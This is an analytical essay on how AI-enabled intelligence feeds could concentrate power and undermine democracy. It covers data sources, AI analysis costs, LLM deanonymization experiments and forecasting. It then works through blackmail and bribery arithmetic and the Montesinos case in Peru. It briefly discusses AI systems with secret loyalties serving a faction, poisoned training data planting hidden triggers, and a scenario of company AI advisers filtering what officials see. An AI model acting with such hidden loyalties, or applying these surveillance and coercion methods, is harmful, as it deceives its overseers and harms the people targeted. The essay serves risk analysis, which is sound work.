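# AI-enabled information monopolies: how control of a worldwide intelligence feed could concentrate power and undermine democracy

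## What a worldwide intelligence feed is and who could control it

An intelligence feed is a searchable, continuously updated picture of what people and institutions are doing, drawn from many sources. Intelligence services and large companies have long kept partial versions. A worldwide feed would cover governments, markets, armed forces and private individuals, and AI systems would read most of the material. The danger depends on who has it. If only one agency, company or small group had such a feed, it could learn of a rival's plans, a judge's debts or a bank's losses early enough to exploit them.

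Suppose an official with access asks whether a neighbouring country will sign a trade agreement next month. Within a minute the system returns a forecast and the evidence for it. Two ministers have stopped answering each other's messages. The finance minister's brother has moved money abroad. A port authority has hired extra customs staff from the first of the month, so somebody in the civil service expects the agreement to be signed. Each of these facts means little alone, and a human team might have needed weeks to put them together. The official then asks which of the two ministers would be easier to influence.

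There is no public evidence that anyone has a feed like this, but many of its parts exist. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence, reports an estimated 349,823 foreign targets in 2025 under Section 702, the provision that lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Anthropic supplies its Claude AI models to US national security agencies for uses that include intelligence analysis, according to its chief executive's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Amodei added that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI can assemble these scattered records into a comprehensive picture of any person's life. He wrote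 this during a contract dispute over that use of AI and offered no measurements, so his claim is mainly evidence of what a leading developer believes is possible.

### Power, leverage and monopoly

Knowledge gives an actor power only if the actor can use it. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They adapt this from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that one party to a social relationship could carry out its will despite resistance. By either definition, an archivist who has read every secret in the building but can do nothing with them has no power.

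Knowledge often turns into power through leverage, the ability to change what another party does by altering what it stands to gain or lose. A threat to publish someone's medical history is leverage. So is a loan offered when the lender knows the borrower is desperate, though this is harder to recognise because the borrower may be grateful. Knowledge can also bring gains without leverage. For example, a trader who learns early that a company will default can profit without influencing anyone, and can spend the money on influence later.

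In an information monopoly, one party knows important things that others cannot learn in time to act on them. Timing is central to the definition because most secrets come out eventually. The holder is whoever controls the feed and decides who sees what, even if it does not own the satellites or write the software. A client is a government, firm or military that relies on a feed someone else controls.

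Lock-in is a self-sustaining concentration of power that nobody can contest or reverse any longer. A party that has governed for forty years but could still lose the next election has not achieved lock-in.

### How to measure a feed

A feed's value to its holder depends on its coverage (how much information it captures), its lead time (how much earlier the holder gets the information than others do), and its exclusivity (how few others have it). A news agency has wide coverage but almost no exclusivity. A company's finance director knows about a coming quarterly loss weeks before the market does, and hardly anyone else knows, but that information covers only one company.

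The value of lead time depends on how long people need to react. A few seconds can be enough in a stock market, but a general who has to move a division needs at least days, and someone who wants to stop a bill may need weeks. The same feed could therefore give its holder a monopoly over traders without giving it one over parliaments.

The three also conflict with each other. Wide coverage requires many suppliers and technicians, any of whom can leak. Every client who gets access reduces exclusivity. Acting on a secret also tends to reveal it. If an army avoids every ambush, its enemy will eventually suspect that its codes are broken and change them. Exclusivity does not require a single holder. If two rival states had equally good feeds, neither would have a monopoly over the other, but both might still have one over everyone else.

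### Seeing and shaping

Monitoring what people do and shaping what they see are separate powers, though people who write about AI and democracy often conflate them. A state can watch its citizens closely without interfering with their newspapers, and a propagandist can spread lies throughout a country while knowing little about any individual in it.

Some of the literature distinguishes having information from shaping what others believe. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) divides power into economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical kinds, which separates custody of data and knowledge (epistemic power) from control of the narrative. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) likewise treats mass surveillance and the manipulation of information as separate ways AI can serve authoritarian rule, including in countries with no authoritarian past.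 Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, drew the most useful distinction in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. She described a case between the accidental confusion that comes with fast change and outright manipulation, in which nobody is deceiving anybody but some actors have a much better picture of events than everyone else.

That middle case is the core of an information monopoly. Shaping begins when the holder starts to supply clients. A ministry that relies on the holder's feed for its picture of the world sees what the holder chooses to include, in the order and at the time the holder picks. The holder can then mislead the ministry by leaving things out, without saying anything false.

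### Who could hold one

An intelligence agency is the obvious candidate to control such a feed because it has legal authority to collect information and is allowed to keep its methods secret. US agencies had about 20% more targets under Section 702 in 2025 than the 291,824 they had in 2024, but this is still far from worldwide coverage. If each target were one person, the 2025 total would be roughly one in 23,000 people alive, though collection also catches anyone who writes to a target, and the count excludes what agencies gather under other authorities. A special court must approve the purposes for which US agencies collect under Section 702, Congress must renew the provision periodically, and ODNI publishes how often agencies search the material for Americans. The FBI used 7,413 such search terms in 2025, up from 5,518. An agency in an autocracy would face few of these checks.

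A head of government with personal control of such an agency would have its reach as well as the power to appoint, dismiss and reward. But the leader would still depend on the agency's staff, and analysts can stall, leak or refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that even dictators need a coalition of supporters to run the state and that these supporters can abandon them, and it gives this as a reason to worry about automated bureaucracies. Stead and Hobbs expect that loyal AI systems could weaken or remove this dependence. Human officials still run the agencies today, so personal control of a feed still requires control of a great many people.

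AI and cloud companies are also candidates because they have models, computing capacity and data. Stead and Hobbs estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Hadshar names Google and OpenAI, along with the US government, among the actors that hold a lot of data. But a company cannot compel a foreign ministry to hand over its correspondence, and selling a model to an agency does not by itself let the company read what the agency's analysts ask it.

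A company is also subject to state power. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. By Amodei's account, the department threatened to drop the company, label it a supply-chain risk and invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. Amodei still refused to allow the two uses, but he conceded that the choice of contractor belonged to the department and offered to help it move to another provider. Other providers were available. According to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026), OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not explicitly prohibit the use of commercially available data on Americans. One developer's refusal therefore does little to keep a capability from a government that can choose among several developers.

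A data-analysis contractor's strength is less visible. It sells data-fusion software, which joins records from separate sources into one account of a person, organisation or event. Its engineers learn how a client's databases fit together, and one contractor may serve a police force, a health service and an army. But the records normally belong to the clients, and a contractor that secretly pooled them would risk losing its contracts and probably being prosecuted.

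The last candidate is a faction inside any of these organisations, perhaps a dozen people with the right passwords. It would have access to whatever the organisation can see but no mandate to use it, so it would depend on secrecy, which becomes harder to keep with each accomplice. An AI system with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one party's interests, could do the accomplices' work. Forethought's researchers have examined this danger mainly in connection with coups.

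No candidate currently has everything a worldwide feed needs. The agencies have the authority, and a few companies have the models and the computing power. Data brokers, which collect and sell records about people they usually don't deal with directly, hold much of the personal data. An alliance could come closer to a worldwide feed than any one of them, but each partner could leave or talk to a journalist. The warning sign would be any arrangement that puts authority, data and models under one command.

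### An information lead in the literature on power

Writers on AI and concentrated power have mostly treated an information advantage as one ingredient among several. Stead and Hobbs, for example, divide extreme AI-driven power concentration into three components. AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power; they use that power to severely disempower a majority of people; and the disempowerment becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or undo it. They might acquire power through exclusive access to the best models or chips, or, in a government's case, by combining AI with its existing security apparatus. The disempowerment might become entrenched because automation leaves rulers with no need for soldiers or taxpayers, or because a society depends on systems it cannot replace. Stead and Hobbs give unequal access to AI-powered analysis one sentence, under the heading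 of epistemic disempowerment.

The framework is still useful as a test. A hedge fund that grew rich on a private feed would satisfy only the first component. An agency that blackmailed a parliament for ten years, then lost its files and its director after an election, might satisfy the first two. But the threshold is high. Secret pressure on one constitutional court would seriously damage a democracy without necessarily disempowering a majority of any population in the sense that Stead and Hobbs intend.

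Hadshar gives her main account in *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours profile first published in 2025. She describes three routes to such concentration. The first is a power grab, in which people use AI to seize control of an existing institution, for instance through an automated army that obeys them. Second, economic forces could make a company or country so rich that it can buy or ignore institutions, especially once governments no longer depend on the taxes and labour of ordinary people. The third is epistemic interference, which erodes most people's ability to understand what is happening and to organise against it. She expects the routes to reinforce one another. She calls the third the least studied and thinks it would probably not produce extreme concentration by itself.

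She illustrates the mixture with an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 its system learns to do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, merges the country's AI development under a classified council, where Apex holds three of nine seats and supplies the security systems, data analytics and AI advisers. By 2032 the president wants to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox. The council's models, which run on Apex's architecture, forecast economic collapse if he does, and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the two companies' systems draft most proposals, evaluate the options and filter what reaches the other council members, so the executives don't need to seize the council outright, although they could.

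Hadshar offers this as a stylised story, so it is evidence only that such a scenario is coherent. It does show how a feed holder's position might look from the inside. The president is a client, and his only analysis of the merger comes from one of the parties to it. He has no second feed to check that analysis against. Apex gets its way mainly by shaping what others see, and what it sees itself plays little part in the story.

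Hadshar's interviewer at 80,000 Hours objected that cheap AI tools might improve everyone's understanding, which would make the gap matter less. Hadshar agreed that understanding will probably improve in general. She doubted that the gap would close, because a few actors own the largest stores of data, and because money that once bought slow human researchers will buy millions of fast AI copies. Her argument is based on how the technology works and has no measurements behind it yet. The objection may also still hold, since a citizen with a good tool may not need to know as much as a government does, only enough to expose its lies or mistakes.

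Other works also give surveillance a secondary role. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes the loss of privacy as a factor that might speed up the concentration of power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an AI surveillance apparatus that could sustain an unshakable regime at home and give it leverage abroad, as part of a wider discussion of decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the leader can keep it indefinitely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists surveillance among several mechanisms that could lock in a regime's values, but adds that the same surveillance might expose a group plotting a coup.

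A lead in information does not establish the rest of the story. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contains a good rule for arguments of this type, which is that concentration alone proves neither catastrophe nor permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts either has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. For an intelligence feed, the explanation has to run through five steps:

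1. Collection: the holder gathers records on enough people and institutions.
2. Analysis: AI turns the records into knowledge that is accurate and early enough to use.
3. Leverage: the holder uses the knowledge to change what officials, firms, armies or clients do.
4. Weakened checks: the courts, legislatures, civil servants and voters who should stop this no longer can.
5. Lock-in: the holder's position sustains itself, and nobody can reverse it.

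Each step can fail. If each had a 50% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five happening would be about 3%. At 80% per step, it would be about 33%. These numbers are illustrations, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The harm begins before the fifth step, for example when a judge changes a ruling because of what the holder knows.

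## How a feed is collected and how AI turns it into usable knowledge

A worldwide feed would need at least seven sources of data. Different organisations control these sources, and each has gaps that the feed's holder would have to fill from the others.

### The sources

Governments control intercepted communications, which they get by tapping cables and by ordering phone and internet companies to hand over messages. The best official measure of the scale of US collection is still the number of Section 702 targets, roughly 350,000. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under a one-year approval that a court gave in March, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). An oversight board's staff found that almost two-thirds of the President's Daily Brief contained Section 702 information in 2025, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's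 *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026).

Encryption leaves the main gap in the feed. Someone who intercepts a message on WhatsApp, which Meta said in 2025 had more than three billion monthly users, can often learn who sent it, to whom and when, but can't read it. However, encryption protects a message only in transit, so an agency can still read it by hacking the phone at either end or joining the conversation. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines the FBI running hundreds of AI personas that spend months earning the trust of protest organisers and then enter their private chat groups, without breaking any encryption.

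The location records that data brokers sell often come from a weather app or a game whose developer has included another company's code. They can also come from the automated auction held when a phone loads an advertisement, because many bidders may receive the phone's advertising number and location. Brokers buy these records from many suppliers, combine them and resell them to advertisers, investors, governments and other brokers. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, settled a case against Gravy Analytics, a broker that had claimed to process more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion phones. Gravy Analytics' subsidiary Venntel sold location data to US government agencies.

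Brokers also trade in purchase records, which they get from loyalty schemes, online shops and other brokers. Much of what they sell is old or wrong. A location record might show that a phone was at a clinic, but the owner may have been visiting a friend there or have lent the phone to someone. People who switch off location sharing disappear from part of the record.

Satellite images come from military agencies and from companies that sell to many kinds of customers, including traders. Planet Labs, an American company, had roughly 200 satellites in 2025 and photographed nearly all of the Earth's land every day, at about three metres to a pixel. Images at that resolution can show a ship or a new building, but not a person. Clouds block ordinary satellite cameras but not radar.

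Police forces, councils, shops and private landlords own street-level cameras and number-plate readers, but a single supplier may store the records of thousands of owners and let them search each other's. Flock Safety, the largest American supplier of plate readers, said in 2025 that its network scanned more than 20 billion vehicles a month. A plate reader identifies the car but not the driver, and it misses people on foot.

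Banks and card networks record most electronic spending. Visa alone processed more than 250 billion transactions in its 2025 financial year. A card network usually receives the shop's name, the time and the amount, but only the shop has a record of what was bought. Cash purchases leave no record with the bank or card network.

Anyone can read public posts, although platforms can charge for copying them in bulk or try to block it. Reddit alone reported about 116 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the London campaign group Privacy International, says US authorities reportedly used AI in early 2025 to go through foreign students' social media accounts. Posts show only what people chose to write, often under invented names.

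The newest source is the logs of AI services, which the AI companies control. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports about 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users by July 2025. People tell chatbots things they would never post, such as their symptoms or a draft resignation letter, and a ministry's questions can reveal its worries. A company that promises to delete its logs may be unable to keep that promise. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case, and the order stayed in force for several months. The logs don't include conversations with models that people download and run on their own machines.

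One source often fills gaps in another. A plate reader can place a car outside a hotel, the driver's phone can confirm who drove it, and a card payment can show that they stayed the night. Two people who leave their phones at home and talk in a park are much harder to monitor, and a decision that someone hasn't yet told anyone about is much harder to detect.

### Why analysis used to be the bottleneck

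Agencies have long been able to collect far more than their staff could read. On 10 September 2001 the US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted two Arabic messages that said, roughly, that the match would begin and zero hour would come the next day, but it did not translate them until 12 September. Nobody has shown that an earlier translation would have stopped the 11 September attacks, but such delays were ordinary at the time.

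The same problem appeared after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of the NSA's collection in 2013. Ball, who reported on those documents for the *Guardian*, recalls that the agency struggled to give Congress examples of success and could point to little more than an $8,500 donation to a Somali terrorist group. He describes a similar problem in London, where cameras are everywhere but hardly anyone watches the recordings. Ball believes AI has removed this limit, so pervasive surveillance now depends only on policy and budgets. His evidence is mostly interviews with police officers, former spies and people in the technology industry, but the cost of using AI to read the collected material can at least be checked.

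The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 and perhaps 189,000 informants, in a country of about 16.4 million. If all the full-time staff had done nothing but listen to recordings for 1,800 hours a year each, they would have heard about 164 million hours of speech a year, or ten hours per citizen.

An hour of speech comes to about 13,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Google charged $0.50 per million tokens of text input for its Gemini 3 Flash model at launch in December 2025. At that price, processing the hour costs about 0.65 cents, and processing everything the whole Stasi could have listened to in a year costs about $1.1 million. Transcribing the speech first would add about $59 million at OpenAI's list price of 0.6 cents a minute for its Whisper service. The total is only about $660 for each member of the Stasi's staff.

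This comparison overstates the machine's advantage in some ways. It leaves out the cost of making the recordings and checking the model's conclusions, and Stasi officers also recruited informants, searched flats and threatened people. But it does show that an agency no longer has to choose which recordings to analyse.

### From recordings to a profile

Transcription and translation come first, because they let an analyst search speech in a language they don't know. In November 2025, Meta released a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages and reported that it got fewer than one character in ten wrong for 78% of them. Forecasting companies already rely on this kind of language coverage. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes an AI agent that recently worked through Amharic results from Ethiopia's election board, though its author works with the company that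 built the agent.

Transcripts can also contain things nobody said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the Whisper transcripts it studied, and some of the inventions were violent. Newer systems may do better, but an analyst who reads only the transcript cannot tell when a threat in it was invented.

The next task is to decide which records belong to the same person. This is easy when two databases share a phone number but hard when they share only a common name. Even records without names can single people out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the combination of postcode, birth date and gender was unique for 87% of Americans, and that four points in place and time were enough to pick out 95% of people in a set of mobile phone records. A wrong match can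 do lasting damage because every later step treats the two people's records as one person's.

Police forces and armies already use systems that combine records in this way. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compares six deployed AI systems, including Flock's plate readers, Britain's facial recognition vans and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in Xinjiang, China. It lists centralising administrative data for police use among the features that enable authoritarian practices. Keeping systems separate does not fully solve this problem, because responsibility then spreads across so many organisations that none has to account for the result.

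Anomaly detection software learns what is normal for a person, a port or a bank account and reports what isn't. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the Xinjiang police app in 2019 and found that it prompted officers to investigate people who used unusually large amounts of electricity or avoided using their front doors. Most unusual behaviour has an ordinary explanation, such as a new heater that raises electricity use.

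A model can then summarise the results for a reader who has ten minutes, leaving out most of the material. The reader can check whether the passages in the summary are accurate, but would have to go back to the originals to find out what the model left out.

### Identifying anonymous accounts

Experiments by Lermen and colleagues give the best public measure of what language models add to matching. They began with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then asked an AI agent with web search to identify the user. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and declined to answer for nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

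At that price, a government could try to identify 300 million people for between $300 million and $1.2 billion. The United States spends roughly $100 billion a year on intelligence. But most people post far less about themselves than regular Hacker News users do, so the success rate would be much lower.

A second experiment started from known identities and looked for their hidden accounts, searching for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The system summarised each profile, shortlisted similar ones, compared the candidates and rated its confidence in the best match. The operator could ignore answers below a chosen confidence level. With that level set so that 99% of the remaining answers were correct, the system found 45.1% of the accounts. An older method, which the researchers adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%.

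Larger crowds offered only limited protection. At a looser setting, where 90% of its answers were correct, the system found 68.3% of the accounts among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate that it would find 27% among 100 million, but that is more than a thousand times as many candidates as they tested. How much a person had written mattered more. In a test on Reddit film forums, the system found 3.1% of the users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

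Lermen and colleagues accept that studying people who link their forum account to their LinkedIn profile probably inflates the share they found, since these people aren't trying to hide and someone who is would reveal less. They argue that the rate of wrong answers should still carry over to other users, because a cautious system can decline to name anyone when the evidence is thin. Their test on real anonymous material is small. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews in which scientists talked to an AI about their work, and the agent identified 9 of the 33 scientists whose interviews the researchers tried. The researchers had to judge those matches by hand and could not confirm them all. The result suggests that removing names from the logs of AI services may not hide who was speaking.

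Lermen and colleagues did not publish their code, and they recommend that platforms limit bulk copying and that AI companies watch for misuse. They doubt that the companies could catch much of it, because each step, such as summarising a profile or ranking search results, looks harmless.

### Forecasting

A holder would also want to know what people will do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that tests compare forecasters with one another, not against a perfect score, because some questions are easy and others nearly impossible. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments.

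In July 2026 several AI systems reached a level statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on ForecastBench, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Some questions in the test, which the institute runs, are about how a series of data, such as a share price, will move. Others, called market questions, come from prediction websites and markets and are about events that may happen only once. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

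The human side of this comparison relies on predictions that the institute last collected from superforecasters in 2024. Since then it has estimated how superforecasters would have done, and it admits that these estimates become less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI following market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting. Good Judgment says its superforecasters did not change their forecasts when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 and markets wrongly predicted that US interest rates would stop rising. The company sells human forecasts, and it chose this single example itself.

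*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) makes a more damaging criticism. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each market question, so they could simply copy it. Of the 527 forecasters on the site by 11 August, 442 did worse than that price, and none clearly beat it after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat it either. A high rank on these questions may therefore mean only that a system has learned not to depart from an accurate market price.

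Tournaments provide some separate evidence. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future describes such contests as closer to exhibition matches than to strict trials, but also says that an AI can do in half an hour research that would take its author a week. For a holder of the feed, that speed may matter more than a small gain in accuracy, because the holder could ask thousands of questions every morning about every minister in a region, more than any team of people could answer.

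AI forecasting is weakest on the questions a feed's holder would care about most. To use leverage over a minister, for example, the holder needs to know what she would do if someone threatened to publish her bank records. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions like this than at ordinary ones. The experts Astral Codex Ten spoke to for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best humans.

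Good forecasting is also for sale. Hedge funds are the quickest buyers, and the start-up Mantic has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. If everyone can buy the same forecaster, the advantage of whoever controls the feed has to come from the data they give it. Mantic already gives its system paywalled data. None of the tests above measures how much intercepted messages or private bank records would improve the forecasts.

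### False alarms

A very accurate test can still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags if its targets are rare. Suppose a government wants to find 3,000 foreign agents among 300 million people, and its test flags 99% of the agents and 0.1% of everyone else. The test would flag 2,970 agents and about 300,000 other people, so only about 1% of the people it flags would be agents.

The general rule is a short formula. If p is the share of the population that the government is looking for, c the share of those it catches and f the share of everyone else it wrongly flags, then

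share of alarms that are right = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

In the example, p is 0.00001, so innocent people outnumber agents by about 100,000 to one, and even a tiny f can produce far more false alarms than correct identifications.

A second test helps greatly if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Running an equally good one on everyone the first test flagged would leave about 2,940 agents and 300 false alarms, so 91% of the people still flagged would be agents. But two tests often make the same mistakes. A journalist who covers terrorism calls extremists and travels to unusual places, so a test based on phone records and another based on travel records may both flag her. The table shows what happens if the second test always repeats some of the first test's false alarms and treats the rest independently.

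| False alarms that the second test always repeats | False alarms left | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 91% |
| 1% | 3,300 | 47% |
| 10% | 30,300 | 9% |
| 50% | 150,000 | 2% |

An overlap of one in a hundred is enough to make about half the alarms false. Using several AI models as separate judges may not prevent this, because they can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of test questions, two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong.

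Lermen and colleagues use a version of the formula with an extra term for naming the wrong person. They report that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match to find, one of their systems could find about 9% of identifiable users, with 90% of its answers correct. That would require the system to wrongly name only about one in a million of the people who had no match. The researchers tested 5,000 such people, too few to establish so low a rate. If the true rate were one in 5,000, only about 4% of the answers would be correct. The researchers warn that their estimates vary a lot when matches are this rare.

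Some real tests produce far fewer false alarms than the one in the example. London's Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces scanned by its live facial recognition cameras in the year to September 2025. At that rate, scanning 300 million people would produce about 1,000 false alarms. But facial recognition only checks whether a face matches a photograph on a list, and the police have no comparable record to match against when they try to detect intentions.

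False alarms are a serious obstacle for an agency that searches a whole population for unknown suspects and then has to convince a court. They matter much less to a holder that starts with a name, such as a judge's, and only has to search her records for something to use against her. A government that wants to frighten people may not mind false alarms at all, since innocent people who fear a visit from the police will also keep quiet.

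### What is known about agencies' use of AI

Most of what agencies do with AI is secret. Privacy International focused on the United Kingdom, using leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' public statements. It concludes that agencies appear to use AI to collect and interpret huge amounts of public and private data, and can probably use it to analyse sentiment, map relationships, track and predict movements and pick out targets. Much of this is inference by a group that campaigns against surveillance.

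In 2024 the then heads of the CIA and MI6 confirmed that their services used AI to summarise, generate ideas and find key information in large amounts of data. Privacy International notes that Britain has given its national security investment fund another £330 million over four years for technologies with both civilian and military uses, which may include AI. The group thinks AI could change surveillance as much as the spread of the unencrypted internet did in the 1990s, though nobody outside the agencies has the evidence to test this properly. It also thinks most agencies use AI with few limits.

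The US military's Maven system is better documented. The Pentagon started it in 2017 because drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch, and it wanted software to pick out vehicles and people. Maven has since expanded, and now uses software from the data-analysis company Palantir to put satellite images, sensor readings and other reports on one map. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the programme, said in 2025 that more than 20,000 people used Maven.

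Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 soldiers using Maven in exercises had matched a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Bloomberg reported the same year that soldiers correctly recognised a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and less than 30% for Maven in snow. Judging by these reports, which predate the latest models, an army may accept more mistakes in exchange for speed. Maven is the closest publicly known system to a feed, but its users mostly want to find military targets, which is a narrower task than understanding a government.

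### Deception, poisoned data and overload

People who are being watched can try to plant false information in a feed. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to convince Germany that the main attack would come at Calais. German intelligence had several agents in Britain whose reports agreed because British intelligence controlled all of them. This was another case of correlated errors, but here an enemy had deliberately caused them.

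Readers of Astral Codex Ten have argued over a modern version, in which a campaign plants false stories or hidden text on websites to mislead AI forecasters. One replied that a model learns early in its training to check a claim against several sources, so a single bad one shouldn't deceive it. Others answered that an attacker could corrupt many sources at once, or the system that decides which sources to trust. These are informal comments, but the second point has historical precedent. Checking works best when the sources are of different kinds, because even if it's easy to plant a hundred articles, it's very hard to fake a satellite image, a series of bank payments and the movements of a thousand phones so that they all agree.

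An attacker can also corrupt a model before anyone uses it, by poisoning its training data. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in October 2025 that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of quite different sizes. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and the largest model was small by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could make an intelligence system miss one country's tanks without anyone noticing. A holder could reduce the risk by choosing its training data carefully and comparing several models, provided they weren't trained on the same poisoned documents.

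Flooding a feed with material is less promising than it used to be. AI can produce endless false messages, but it can also process them for less than a cent per hour of speech. Adding people to act on the results is harder. Checking the 300,000 false alarms in the earlier example, at one day each, would keep more than 1,300 investigators busy for a year. A holder that skipped the checks would save their salaries but would be acting on a list that was 99% wrong.

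## Leverage over officials, judges and journalists

Suppose the holder of a feed finds in a judge's records a payment that she hid from the tax office. The holder could threaten to publish the records. It could tip off a friendly prosecutor, who charges her and ignores colleagues who did the same thing. If it sees that the money went on her son's medical bills, it could offer to pay the next one. Or it could leave her alone, learn from her messages how she is going to rule, and settle a case that it would otherwise lose. Unlike a threat, a prosecution or a bribe, this last method doesn't depend on changing what she does, so it works even if she never finds out about it.

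### When a threat works

A target gives in when complying costs less than refusing. Let C be the cost of complying, p the probability that the holder exposes a target who refuses, and L the loss that exposure would bring. The target complies when

C < pL

If the judge puts the harm from exposure at 100 and the harm from changing her ruling (C) at 20, she has reason to comply when the probability of exposure if she refuses is above 20%. C includes the burden on her conscience and the risk that someone discovers she fixed a case. Real people don't follow the formula exactly, and a frightened judge may comply at a much lower probability, while a stubborn one may refuse however high it is.

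The formula also assumes that the secret stays hidden if she complies. If it would come out even then with probability q, she should comply only when C < (p − q)L. With p at 50% and q at 40%, complying reduces her expected loss by only 10, so she shouldn't comply if C is 20.

The holder of a secret has to make the judge believe both its threat to publish and its promise not to if she complies, and she has reasons to doubt each. Publishing the secret after she refuses won't change her ruling and may reveal how the holder got it. If she complies, the holder still has the secret and can make another demand. If she expects five demands, each a fifth as bad for her as exposure, meeting them all would be as bad as exposure, and she should refuse the first. A holder with many targets has more reason to keep its word, since a reputation for doing so makes the next target easier to coerce. But targets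 who don't know about one another can't learn from how it treated the others.

Selective prosecution avoids some of these difficulties. If the judge really did break the law, the public sees an ordinary tax case and nobody asks where the tip came from. The holder needs a cooperative prosecutor and evidence of an offence, which a complete set of anyone's financial records may well contain. A bribe has to exceed C by enough to compensate the target for the risk of getting caught. Private knowledge helps the holder find people who need money and avoid those who would report the offer. Accepting a bribe also creates a new secret that the holder can use against the target later.

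### How few people matter

The holder can reverse a close vote with leverage over only a few people, even if everyone else is honest. In a 100-seat chamber that splits 52 to 48, it needs to change three votes. If it can only get members to stay at home, it needs five absences from the majority, which leaves 47 votes against 48. On a court that divides three to two, it needs to change one judge's vote.

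Wider margins are much harder to overturn. Reversing a 70 to 30 vote would require 21 members to switch sides, and party leaders would notice. Leverage over individuals is most useful when an institution is already closely divided and whoever holds the leverage knows which members are wavering.

### Montesinos in Peru

The best-documented example comes from Peru in the 1990s. Alberto Fujimori, a political novice, won the presidency in 1990 and put Vladimiro Montesinos in charge of the intelligence service. Montesinos was a lawyer whom the army had expelled on charges of selling secrets. Fujimori suspended Congress and the constitution in 1992, but by 1995 Peru again had elections, courts, opposition parties and private television. Montesinos then used bribery to control these institutions from inside, and he kept receipts and videotapes. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004)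 reconstructs the scheme from those records. The evidence on the size of the bribes covers 1998 to 2000, when his main aim was a third term for Fujimori.

Vladimiro Montesinos, intelligence chief to Peru's president Alberto Fujimori, tapped the phones of enemies and allies alike. In his office, 25 screens showed live video from hidden cameras in places such as the presidential palace, Congress and the courts. His agents also hid cameras in a brothel, and he used the recordings for blackmail. But he relied mainly on money. He made politicians sign receipts and written promises of loyalty, and he filmed himself handing over the cash. The films incriminated him too, but recipients couldn't expose him without exposing themselves. The films could also have ruined Fujimori, who therefore couldn't fire him. Montesinos usually paid by the month, so recipients who turned on him would also lose future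 income.

| Who took the money | Usual monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 |
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000 for all judges |
| Owners of the three biggest television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | over $3 million for all channels |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because the records are incomplete.

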